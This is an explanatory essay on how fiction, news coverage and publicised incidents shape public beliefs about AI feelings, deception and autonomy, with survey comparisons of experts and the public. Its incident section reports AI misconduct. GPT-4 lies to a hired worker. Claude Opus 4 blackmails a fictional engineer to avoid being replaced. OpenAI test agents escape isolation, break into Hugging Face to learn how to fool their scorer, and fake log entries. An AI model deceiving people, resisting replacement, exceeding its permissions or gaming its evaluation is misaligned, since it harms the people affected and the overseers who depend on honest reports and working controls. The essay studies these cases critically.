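This comes to +0.20 for someone who follows technology news every day but rarely talks about technology, −0.25 for someone who talks about it every day but rarely follows the news, and −0.07 for someone who does both every day. Two people who watch science fiction equally often can therefore move in opposite directions, which would explain why it appeared to have no effect on average.

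Brewer and colleagues expected positive news to encourage a favourable view of fictional machines. They also suggested that conversations might reinforce frightening examples, as had happened in focus groups about nuclear energy and genetics. The results fit both ideas, but allowing for these combinations only slightly increased the share of the variation in people's final attitudes that the researchers could explain, from 48.5% to 49.3%.

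Interviewing people twice doesn't completely remove self-selection. A woman who has just taken up programming may start reading technology news and, over the next six months, become more enthusiastic about AI because of the programming. The news would then appear to have caused the change. The study also ended two years before ChatGPT, when most people had little direct experience of AI to compare with what they read or watched.

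### Assigning people a film

Experimenters can avoid self-selection by deciding at random who watches what. In *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues invited students to watch a full-length film together. They randomly assigned 29 of the 56 students in the final sample to *Robot & Frank*, about the friendship between an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia and his service robot. The other 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which has no robot and is about a man who says he has built a time machine. Both are science fiction films from the summer of 2012, and the students found them equally absorbing.

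Afterwards, the students who had watched the robot film had a clearer idea of what service robots could do for elderly people. They scored 1.00 point higher on a five-point scale, and the difference was still 0.97 points about 16 days later. This isn't surprising, since they had just watched a robot helping an old man, and one of the statements they rated was that they "could name several chores" such robots could help with.

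The film didn't make students noticeably more willing to use a robot themselves. The differences were 0.16 points immediately afterwards and 0.12 points two weeks later, and both could easily be due to chance. With so few people, the first result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.3 points to a rise of about 0.7.

The researchers nevertheless concluded that the film increased acceptance indirectly. They estimated this in three steps:

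1. Watching the robot film raised clarity by 1.00 point.
2. For each extra point of clarity, students felt 0.38 points more strongly that service robots fitted their own principles and outlook.
3. For each extra point on that measure, they were 0.79 points more willing to use a robot.

Multiplying these numbers gives 0.30, the estimated indirect effect. But only the first step comes from random assignment. The other two are associations between students' answers to different questions, and a student who already liked robots could have scored high on all of them. The indirect effect is also larger than the total effect, so if both estimates are exactly right, the film must also have put students off robots in some other way. Appel and colleagues suggest this is possible, because a clearer idea of a technology may also make people dislike it.

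*Robot & Frank* is a gentle film, and Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a story about dangerous technology might have had the opposite effect, so their experiment can't show whether *The Terminator* frightens people. It does show that a single film can give people a more definite idea of a machine they have never encountered, and that this idea can last at least two weeks.

Two of the researchers, Martina Mara and Markus Appel, had earlier compared a short story about a robot with a leaflet about the same robot. People who read the story found the robot less eerie, apparently because it seemed more human to them. A story can thus make a machine seem more human and less threatening, so fiction doesn't always lead people to see a mind in a machine and fear it.

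### Frightening pictures and articles

James Bingaman and colleagues (2021) tested more threatening material than Appel and colleagues, whose film had no villain. They showed people pictures of either menacing AIs such as Skynet or friendly helper robots, along with a text that presented AI either as progress or as a danger that people might not be able to control. According to Brewer and colleagues, support for AI was highest among people who got the hopeful text with friendly robots, and lowest among those who got the alarming text with menacing AIs.

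This is stronger evidence than a survey would be that media can change people's attitudes, and it suggests that a picture has more effect when the accompanying text has the same message. A newspaper that illustrates a warning about AI with a metal skull may alarm its readers more than either the picture or the warning would alone. But the researchers questioned people only once, so the effect might have worn off by the next day. People who say they oppose AI after reading a warning may also have accepted the warning without expecting anything like Skynet.

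An experiment needs a comparison group to show that a film changed anything. Pintér describes a study in which 128 engineering students watched science fiction films and read an article about people and robots. Afterwards, nearly half thought a technological takeover was realistic. Nobody had asked their views beforehand, so the study can't show whether the films persuaded them, reassured them or made no difference.

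Some evidence suggests that people are more cautious about what they learn from unrealistic stories. Appel and colleagues describe experiments in which David Rapp and his colleagues put pieces of information into stories and then asked people questions about the real world. People used the information in their answers even when it came from a fantastical story, but less than when it came from an ordinary one. If science fiction works the same way, viewers may discount what they learn about computers from a film set on a spaceship. A film like *Her*, in which people ride trains and work in offices, might influence them more.

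Meeting a real machine can also change expectations taken from films. Pintér describes an Austrian-led study in which people discussed robots in films and the media, and some met a robot on the street. Films had raised their expectations and given them some fears, but both became more realistic for those who met the robot. This supports the prediction that direct experience weakens ideas taken from fiction, although a slow street robot is probably less unsettling than a chatbot that claims to be lonely.

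### What two reviews concluded

Two recent reviews of this research reach different conclusions. Duan and colleagues say that negative portrayals in science fiction "significantly increase fear and anxiety" about AI. Pintér concludes that fiction gives people shared references for thinking about AI, but that its effects depend on the viewer, the people around them and the news.

Pintér's conclusion fits the evidence better. The review by Duan and colleagues lists nine studies, but several didn't measure how audiences react. In one, Cave and Dihal sorted stories by the hopes and fears they express. Another compared how Chinese and American newspapers covered a computer that plays the board game Go. A third is a philosophical book about the moral status of machines, although the review was supposed to include only journal articles.

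The review by Duan and colleagues also seems to count the same survey twice. It lists Liang and Lee's survey, and separately cites a 2011 article on the ethics of robotics for the finding that 26% of Americans had heightened fear of robots and AI. Pintér attributes that figure to Liang and Lee. Without the duplicate, the review's main numerical evidence linking science fiction to fear is the correlation of 0.06.

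By Duan and colleagues' description, none of the nine studies randomly assigned people to watch a frightening film. The reviewers rated most of them medium quality and called the results mixed, so their claim about what science fiction "increases" is much stronger than their own assessment of the evidence supports. They also left out the surveys by Young and Carpenter and by Brewer and colleagues, as well as Bingaman's experiment, which are among the most informative studies on the subject.

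Pintér found few experiments and no studies of long-term effects. Brewer and colleagues covered six months, a long time for a survey, but cultivation is supposed to take years. By March 2020, a 50-year-old respondent could have been watching films about dangerous computers for four decades. Any effect of those films would already have been part of the attitude the researchers measured at the start.

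### Feelings, lies and independence

Most of this research is about whether people like AI, fear it or want to use it. Much less of it covers whether people expect AI to feel, deceive or act on its own.

Researchers have studied autonomy more than consciousness or deception. Liang and Lee asked about fear of autonomous robots, and Young and Carpenter asked about autonomous weapons. But people can fear or oppose such machines without expecting them to choose their own goals, and neither survey established whether science fiction creates that expectation.

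None of the surveys or experiments tested whether watching a film makes people think real AI has feelings. Mara and Appel came closest, but they measured how human a robot seemed, and a robot can seem human without seeming able to suffer. The video that presented chatbots as possible companions affected how much mind people saw in them, but it wasn't fiction or news.

Deception is the least studied of the three. HAL and Ava are famous for misleading people, but none of these researchers asked whether films about them make viewers suspect chatbots of lying. News could have a stronger effect here than fiction, because a report that a real system deceived someone is some evidence about real systems.

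A single experiment could test whether films change each of the three expectations. Researchers could randomly assign people to watch *Her*, *Ex Machina*, *The Terminator* or a film without any AI, then ask whether today's chatbots have feelings, deceive people on purpose and pursue their own goals. If people base their idea of AI on a particular story, *Her* should mainly affect their answers about feelings and *Ex Machina* their answers about deception. If all three films raised all three expectations, people would seem to be reacting to a general idea of thinking machines. Cultivation would be much harder to test this way, because researchers can't control what people watch on television for 40 years.

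## Real incidents and how they were reported

A report about a real machine could change people's expectations more than a film does, because readers can treat it as evidence. Six incidents between 2017 and 2026 attracted a lot of attention. In three, the story that spread went beyond the evidence. In the other three, an AI system did something that was alarming even when described accurately, though some coverage got important details wrong.

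### Facebook's bots and their "language"

In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook collected a large set of negotiations between people and used them to train programs to negotiate in typed conversation. Neither side could see how much the other valued each item, so they had to reach a deal by talking.

When two of the programs, Bob and Alice, negotiated with each other, their sentences stopped being normal English. Alice began one line with "balls have zero to". The programs' scores depended on the deal, not on grammar, so nothing kept their wording close to English.

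The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) describes how other outlets covered Facebook's chatbots. The Sun asked, "Are machines taking over?", and the Australian channel Seven News called it an "artificial intelligence emergency". The Logical Indian's *Did Facebook Shut Down A “Creepy AI” For Inventing Its Own Language?* (2017) lists more headlines, including "Stopping a Skynet scenario before it begins".

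The researchers had not panicked. eWeek's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry* notes that similar things had happened in earlier experiments and that Facebook had explained in a blog post that this might happen. Sneha (2017), in *How The Story Of Facebook "Shutting" Its AI*, reports that Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, said they had reprogrammed the bots to use English rather than shut them down. Dazed says the researchers did end the experiment, but only because the garbled chat was no use to them.

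The headlines encouraged people to expect machines to slip out of human control, but none of the viral headlines that The Logical Indian lists mentions a behaviour that was much closer to deception. According to Dazed, the bots sometimes pretended to be interested in an item so that giving it up later would look like a sacrifice.

### An interview with LaMDA

In June 2022, Blake Lemoine claimed that Google's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, which contributed to the expectation that AI has feelings. His main evidence was a conversation. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* reports that in one transcript the chatbot discussed its rights and said that it believed it was a person and was afraid of being turned off.

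Lemoine (2022) explains in *Is LaMDA Sentient?* that he and a colleague joined several chat sessions into a single interview and edited some of their own prompts for readability, but never LaMDA's replies. Readers therefore can't always tell exactly what LaMDA was replying to, which matters because a chatbot's answers depend heavily on the question. Early in the interview, Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and asked if that was true. A program trained to continue conversations plausibly would probably agree.

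Journalists mostly presented the claim that Google's chatbot was sentient as Lemoine's own. The Washington Post broke the story with *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* (Tiku, 2022), a headline that attributed the belief to him. Two days later, *A.I. experts say the Google researcher’s claim that his chatbot became ‘sentient’* (Kahn, 2022) reported that almost all AI researchers thought he was wrong. The exaggeration in this case came from an engineer who worked on the system, and some readers may have trusted him more than they would a newspaper.

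The headline of Prater (2022), *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient*, could be misread to mean that Google was silencing a man who had discovered something. According to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, Google's stated reason was that he had broken confidentiality by hiring a lawyer to defend LaMDA's right to exist and by talking to a member of Congress. A spokesperson said the company had told him there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and "lots of evidence against it".

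### Who was talking on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents only, opened on 28 January 2026. Within days, agents there seemed to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism, writing manifestos against humanity and inventing a secret language, much like the one in the Facebook story. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", meaning the point at which machines would outpace human understanding.

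Some of the most famous posts were not by agents. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) describes several investigations of the site. The news outlet 404 Media found that a security flaw let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most viral screenshots traced back to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's claimed 1.5 million agents.

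Li tried to use the timing of posts to estimate how often people were involved. The software behind the agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the site and perhaps post. An owner who tells an agent to post immediately disrupts this schedule. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. An account that posts almost exactly every four hours gets a ratio near 0, while one that posts five times in an evening and then not again for two days gets a high ratio. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

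Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% counted as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between. These are shares of accounts, not posts, and the autonomous accounts posted about twice as often. Most of the 55,932 agents in the data posted too rarely to classify.

The timing of an agent's posts can mislead in both directions about human influence. An agent may post irregularly because its server is unreliable. One that posts on a regular schedule may still be repeating its owner's ideas because, as *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out, people write the files that set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules. An agent told to preach can do so every four hours without further help from its owner.

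Li also looked for the first account to post about each of six viral themes and compared how common each theme was before and after a shutdown of about 44 hours.

| Theme | Timing of the first account's posts | How many times rarer the theme was after the shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Irregular | 2.5 |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9 |
| Promoting cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.5 |
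| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2 |
| "My human" (agents talking about their owners) | Could not be classified | 3.9 |
| Secret languages | Could not be classified | 1.6 |

Li concludes that the viral stories were "overwhelmingly human-driven", partly because none of them began with a clearly autonomous account. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Li could classify only four of the accounts that started the stories. If 15.3% of accounts are autonomous and each story is equally likely to start with any account, the chance that none of the four would be autonomous is 51%.

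The declines after the shutdown are not much better evidence, since a joke religion may lose popularity for many reasons. Mentions of "my human" fell by almost three-quarters, but Li attributes that phrase to the site's suggestions for posts rather than to owners.

Li used the shutdown to check that timing reveals human involvement, but gives inconsistent accounts of what happened afterwards. Li says in one place that regular agents returned late because their owners had to notice the problem and log them in again, and in another that they returned early because they didn't need their owners' help.

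People wrote or prompted some of what appeared on Moltbook, and probably much of it, but nobody has a reliable figure. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that some of the content may come from people imitating agents, and *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) did not check that all of its accounts were non-human. Anyone who took the posts as a sign of machine consciousness needed to know at least that machines had written them unprompted. Even then, a model trained on human writing could write about an inner life without having one.

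### GPT-4 and the hired worker

In the other three cases, people had better reasons to be alarmed. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC) tested it. The model needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs.

According to OpenAI's description, reproduced by Boing Boing (2023), the worker then asked, apparently as a joke, whether the customer was a robot. When the testers prompted the model to reason out loud, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

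This is unusually clear evidence of strategic deception, because the model wrote down the purpose of the falsehood before stating it. But it comes from a single conversation, and the testers would have learned more by repeating it with different incentives, such as a worker who didn't mind helping a robot.

Futurism mistakenly described the prompt to reason out loud as an instruction that the model "should not reveal that I am a robot". This made the test sound less worrying, because the model would only have been following an instruction. But Futurism also made the test sound much worse by calling it a "terrifying example of an algorithm being able to escape human control".

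GPT-4 didn't escape anyone's control. *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, by a self-described layperson who read ARC's six-page log, says the model had a great deal of human help. It says the worker had already completed the original task without asking about robots, and the lie came up only after ARC's staff told the model to log into an account. It also says the last CAPTCHA timed out and the model never got in. OpenAI's description, which Vice quotes, ends with the worker providing the results. The two accounts differ on whether the deception worked, but in both, people set the goal.

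The AI Incident Database, which catalogues harm involving AI, filed the GPT-4 test under "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". Someone who reads only that label would conclude that GPT-4 had goals of its own. The transcript gives a different reason to worry, which is that GPT-4 may lie to achieve a goal it has been given.

### Claude and the engineer's affair

Anthropic published the results of safety tests on two new models in its *System Card* (2025). In *Agentic Misalignment*, Willison quotes the passage that became famous. Testers gave one of the models, Claude Opus 4, emails implying that another AI would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Claude often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

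The engineer, the affair and the company were all fictional. Journalists generally said so, though not always in the headline. Fortune (2025) called the scenario a "fictional test" in its summary, and Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) mentioned further down that the emails were made up. The Decoder wrote that in simulated threats Claude "sometimes started showing a mind of its own".

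The most widely repeated figure was that Claude resorted to blackmail in 84% of runs of a scenario designed to tempt it. PC Gamer noted as context that the testers had told Claude to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. When Claude had more options, Anthropic found that it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

The 84% figure from the test can't show how often Claude would blackmail a customer, but it is still troubling that an AI agent with access to someone's email might do so at all. The threat would be just as bad for a real engineer who received it even if, as a sceptic could say, Claude treated the emails as a story and wrote the obvious next scene. That might explain the behaviour without any wish to survive.

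The blackmail test mainly reinforced the expectation that machines will act against people to protect themselves, as HAL does when the astronauts plan to switch him off. Blackmail isn't necessarily deceptive, since the threat can be sincere. Willison notes that Anthropic later tested 16 models and said the problem was not unique to its own models.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Nobody was in danger from Claude's blackmail, but in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a real company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained some private data. OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software. It had tried to isolate the agents from each other and from the internet, but they had found ways around both restrictions.

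OpenAI (2026) first explained the attack on 21 July, saying that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test and had gone to Hugging Face for the answers. This became the usual version in the press. A month later, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, which examined about 1,300 records of what the agents had done, including the reasoning they wrote as they worked. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, which both study the risks of advanced AI.

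They found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents could produce the answer to any of their tasks. But they expected an automated scorer to reject answers they had obtained improperly, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

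In the Hugging Face incident, AI agents that already had the answers to a test broke into a system to learn how they would be scored, because they thought the scorer would check their working. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the scorer looked only at the answer, so the break-in did nothing for the agents' scores.

In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) explained the correction to Fortune's readers and called the attack "an elaborate cover up". OpenAI's August account still describes looking up solutions online as a main motive. Both motives probably played a part, since the investigators also found some agents looking for solutions to particular tasks.

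The corrected motive makes the case more relevant to deception. At least a fifth of the agents whose records the investigators examined showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their own actions. About 7% of the records contained faked entries, although all the fakes the investigators found were small tests. The agents' written reasoning about this always concerned fooling the scorer. In a shorter summary, Greenblatt (2026) adds that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". In one of the worst examples, an agent submitted a harmful software change with a misleading description.

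Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) reported that some agents "tried to conceal their behavior". That is accurate, but many readers probably pictured machines hiding from their owners.

Journalists and experts also argued about whether the agents had "gone rogue". The Week's *Rogue AI* (2026) asked whether humans had lost control and said that OpenAI's technology "has a mind of its own". Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026), disagreed: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." A separate article in The Week's British edition, also titled *Rogue AI*, quoted the writer Jamie Bartlett making a similar point, that the models had single-mindedly performed their task.

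Woodward was right that the agents hadn't turned against people, and nothing in the investigators' findings suggests that they wanted freedom or revenge. They were still trying to pass a test, but they disobeyed their instructions as well as acting autonomously. They had been told that only one way of solving each task was allowed and that any other would fail. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside the task, and that over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the board joined in anyway.

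Not every agent took part. OpenAI quotes one that described the attack as "clearly unethical" and added, "We won't." Another had doubts but continued after a different agent told it to go ahead.

Some critics have played the incident down too far. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, argues that the agents were not "cheating" or "hacking" but following a logical path because OpenAI had failed to restrict them properly. Poor restrictions explain how the agents got out, but not why an agent would write that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and carry on.

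The incident is also a poor guide to how ordinary chatbots behave. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that the main model was an internal prototype the company never intended to release. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards, let the agents work for far longer than customers can, and given them tasks that may have been impossible. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI estimates that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software can reduce the tendency to break into other systems more than a hundredfold. However, GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack.

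The investigators' conclusions about motive are less certain than the basic facts. They took no payment, but OpenAI chose the period they studied and could remove confidential information from their report. They say they noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They had only six days at OpenAI's offices, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the records, and they admit they can't rule out that it misled them. But Hugging Face itself had detected the break-in before it knew whose agents were responsible.

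Some of the published messages may also lead people to think that the agents had feelings. One agent wrote "OH MY GOD!" when it found the message board. The investigators say that agents often "expressed great excitement", which describes the text accurately but doesn't establish that anything felt excited.

### What developers say about their own systems

Developers' statements can influence public beliefs even when there has been no incident. In February 2022, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote on Twitter that the large neural networks of the time might be "slightly conscious", but offered no evidence. In early 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company didn't know whether its models were conscious but was open to the possibility.

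Neither man claimed to know that AI is conscious, but people may remember the idea and forget that it was tentative. In the experiments with imaginary humanlike machines, people thought a system was more likely to be conscious when experts said it was. But there is no sign that Sutskever's remark had this effect on the public, since the share of Americans who thought sentient AI existed hardly changed between 2021 and 2023.

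Developers also discourage the belief that chatbots are conscious, as Google did in 2022. According to a later caption in *Google's AI chatbot* (Prater, 2022), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has warned about people becoming convinced of this. Someone who trusts AI developers would get a different answer depending on which of them they listened to.

Companies also have reasons to describe their products as dangerous. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Hindustan Times (*‘Primarily a PR story’*) that OpenAI had been running the same campaign since 2019. He thinks the company openly calls its technology dangerous to imply that it is powerful and worth investing in. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, criticized talk of AI "going rogue" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, saying that it moves the blame from the company to the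 model.

Klingebiel and Thickstun were both responding to OpenAI's first statement in July. Klingebiel's criticism fits the August account less well, because OpenAI admitted there that its staff had missed early warnings and that its best monitoring wasn't running on the test. Thickstun may be right about OpenAI's motives, but the account could benefit OpenAI and still be true. Outsiders confirmed that the agents had done roughly what OpenAI said, but corrected its explanation of why they did it.

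The warnings of September 2026 are harder to check because they were about the future. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reports that Amodei, Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for slower development, although they have often disagreed about regulation. OpenAI had already called the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", and in September it disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour.

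These incidents are good evidence that today's agents can get past today's safeguards when a company is careless. They are weaker evidence that people will lose control of future systems, because developers can also improve the safeguards. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. But it made that estimate when it already knew what to look for, and future agents may be better at avoiding detection. A reader could accept everything in the August reports and still disagree with the September warnings.

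### What readers made of it

Researchers can tell from these cases what people could have read, but not what they believed afterwards. *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4* says that most people have heard only sensational accounts of the TaskRabbit test, but it cites no survey, and many people have probably never heard of the test. People who shared the story about Facebook's bots may have been frightened by it or found it funny.

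Even people's behaviour can be hard to interpret. Li takes a 1,800% rise in a cryptocurrency linked to Moltbook as a sign of how readily people see minds in machines, but buyers only had to believe that other people would later pay more for it.

The six cases are also famous partly because they are dramatic, so we can't infer from them what most people hear about AI. Agents that stay within their instructions rarely make the news. Similarly, the best-known reactions came from people like Musk, whose views on AI were far from typical before these events.

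A belief can spread after an incident without spreading because of it. According to the caption in Prater's article, many others have become convinced since 2022 that chatbots are conscious. Lemoine may have influenced some of them, but hundreds of millions of people have talked to a chatbot since then and could have reached the idea on their own.

The polls taken around the Hugging Face incident found no lasting change in the share of American voters who think AI could get out of control. A rise wouldn't have shown that the press had misled anyone, because someone who read the investigators' report carefully would also have good reason to be more worried about AI agents acting on their own.

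## Researchers and the public asked the same questions

In May 2024, AI researchers and American adults gave similar answers about whether AI feels anything. The median researcher put the chance that some AI system already had subjective experience at 1%, and the median American put it at 5%. The median respondent in each group thought such a system more likely than not to exist by 2100. These figures come from *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, in which a team led by Noemi Dreksler asked both groups the same questions. Other comparisons between researchers and the public are less exact, and there is almost no comparable data on deception.

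### When AI will have experiences

The team defined subjective experience for respondents as "the ability to experience the world from a single point of view" and gave seeing, hearing, pleasure and pain as examples. This is broader than the Sentience Institute's definition of sentience.

The 582 researchers had published in 2022 at one of five leading conferences or in a leading journal. The 825 American adults came from Prolific's "Representative Sample" option. Some respondents estimated the chance that an AI with subjective experience would exist by each of three given dates.

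| By | Researchers' median | Middle half of researchers | Public's median | Middle half of the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1% | 0–10% | 5% | 0–25% |
| 2034 | 25% | 5–60% | 30% | 6.5–60% |
| 2100 | 70% | 30–95% | 60% | 24–95% |

Answers varied much more within each group than between the two groups. For 2100, the middle half of researchers' answers ran from 30% to 95%, meaning that a quarter of researchers gave 30% or less and another quarter gave 95% or more. Researchers also disagreed about 2024. Their median answer was 1%, but their average was 12% because a quarter of them gave 10% or more.

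Other respondents saw a probability and named the year when conscious AI would become that likely. The median answer in both groups was 2030 for a 10% chance and 2050 for a 50% chance. For a 90% chance, it was 2100 among researchers and 2075 among the public. The dates make both groups sound more certain than the 70% and 60% in the table. But these respondents couldn't answer "never", so anyone who thought conscious machines were impossible had to make up a date. The team also left out answers of 9999 or later, which probably removed some of the firmest sceptics. The percentages in the table are therefore more reliable.

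On a separate question, the median American gave a 25% chance that no AI would ever have subjective experience, compared with 10% for the median researcher.

Both groups also tended to overestimate other people's estimates. Researchers guessed that the median for 2034 was 50% among both other researchers and the public. The public guessed 50% for researchers and 40% for itself. The actual medians were 25% for researchers and 30% for the public. One possible reason is that the news covers an engineer who thinks his chatbot is sentient but not his doubtful colleagues. The mistake could also spread belief in AI consciousness, because people give weight to what experts say about it. However, respondents who gave years instead of percentages guessed their own group's median almost exactly, so the mistake may depend on how the question is asked.

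The public sample came from Prolific, whose volunteers are more sceptical than the wider public about today's AI but more open to the idea of sentient AI in the future. The public's true median may therefore be higher than 5% for 2024 and lower than 60% for 2100.

### What an AI could do without feeling anything

The groups disagreed more about whether an AI needs subjective experience to do certain tasks. Most of the public thought it would need it to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. There was no task on the list for which most researchers thought so. A user who gets good advice about a divorce from a chatbot may therefore take the advice as a sign that the chatbot has feelings, where a researcher would see only a capable program. The user could instead conclude that the chatbot isn't really providing therapy.

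The median researcher and the median American both gave a 60% chance that people would recognise an AI with subjective experience. The median American would want to be 67% sure before giving an AI any moral consideration, and the median researcher 65%. Probably few respondents were that sure about the AI of 2024.

The team also asked how an AI should behave and be treated if people were confident it had subjective experience. Large majorities in both groups said it should behave honestly and fairly and answer for its actions. Support was lowest for giving it autonomy, political rights such as voting, or rights to things like energy and software updates, though 49% of the public and 35% of researchers supported the rights to energy and updates. Both groups were much keener to protect animals and the environment than such an AI, which they ranked closer to businesses.

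The public was more cautious than researchers about building these systems at all. Among the public, 41% agreed that developers should never choose to build an AI with subjective experience and 31% disagreed, compared with 17% and 59% of researchers. Two-thirds of the public wanted governments to regulate immediately, while researchers split almost evenly (41% for, 40% against). Most researchers (66%) opposed outright bans, and the public was divided (31% for, 41% against).

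Some of this caution may come from fear of AI rather than concern for it. Among the public, 59% agreed that AI systems with subjective experience would be more dangerous to humanity than those without, and 14% disagreed. Among researchers, 46% agreed and 25% disagreed. Similarly, people who read about the imaginary assistant Corion assumed that an AI with feelings would also act on its own. But the team can't say how much of the support for rules came from this fear. For example, 85% of the public and 68% of researchers wanted developers to introduce safeguards now, but the question didn't specify whether these would protect people or AI.

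### Where experts are more hopeful

Experts and the public were much further apart when the Pew Research Center asked about the effects of AI on society. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The experts lived in the United States, had written for or presented at an AI conference in 2023 or 2024, and said their work related to AI. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that 56% of the experts and 17% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of data about AI, gives the answers for particular areas of life.

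| Share expecting a positive effect on | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| School education | 61% | 24% |
| Arts and entertainment | 48% | 20% |
| The environment | 36% | 20% |
| Criminal justice | 32% | 19% |
| Personal relationships | 22% | 7% |
| The news people get | 18% | 10% |
| Elections | 11% | 9% |

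The AI Index concludes that experts and the public disagree on nearly everything except that AI will hurt elections and personal relationships. The table is weaker evidence of shared fear than this conclusion suggests, because its percentages count only people who were hopeful. The rest include people who expected no effect or weren't sure. Experts were also three times as likely as the public to be hopeful about relationships.

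The difference is clearer on employment. Among the public, 64% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years and 5% expected more, compared with 39% and 19% of experts. But experts saw more risk to truck drivers' jobs than the public did, so many of them agree with Ron Theusch, the driver from Minnesota.

None of these questions is about machines that feel, deceive or act on their own. A 2025 Elon University survey included a question about people's own independence. It found that 48% of US adults and 30% of experts expected AI to do more harm than good to people's decision-making by 2035, which is a fear that people will rely on machines too much.

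### Forecasts from experts and the public

The Forecasting Research Institute's results suggest that the public expects AI to advance less in the near future than experts do. Expectations of rapid progress therefore may not explain why the public fears AI more. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's project, which regularly asks AI experts for numerical predictions. The institute also asks superforecasters, who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public. It weights the public's answers to match the US population, but most of these respondents have taken part in earlier research and may be more used to such questions than other people.

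According to Stanford HAI, the public agreed with experts on only 9% of the forecasts about what AI will be able to do. Where they disagreed, the public expected slower progress 71% of the time. Experts predicted that 30% of US adults would use an AI companion daily by 2040, while the public predicted 20%. In one exception, the public gave AI a better chance than experts did of solving a famous open problem in mathematics.

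One figure in the AI Index makes the gap between experts and the public look much too large. The chapter highlights report that experts expect AI to assist 80% of US work hours by 2030, while the public expects 10%. The chapter's text gives the experts' figure as 18%, and so does Portfolio.

A forecast can also measure something other than what readers assume. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* had to be revised after a critic pointed out a problem with one question. Panellists had to predict what other panellists would say about AI progress, which is different from predicting how likely that progress is. Someone who thinks there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow doesn't expect 70% of people to report afterwards that it rained.

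In Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the panel also asked experts, superforecasters and the public how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article, gives the median expert's answers as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 0.1%, 0.88% and 2.4% for the same years. The Insider.gr article has no figure for the public.

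Even the experts' 5% covers more than the chance that AI will rebel, because panellists also had engineered diseases, autonomous weapons and nuclear escalation in mind. One wrote that deaths on this scale would probably involve human decisions. When the institute told forecasters to assume rapid progress in AI, both groups' estimates roughly doubled.

### Extinction and loss of control

The best-known figures on what AI researchers fear come from AI Impacts, a research organisation that surveyed them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts ran the latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026.

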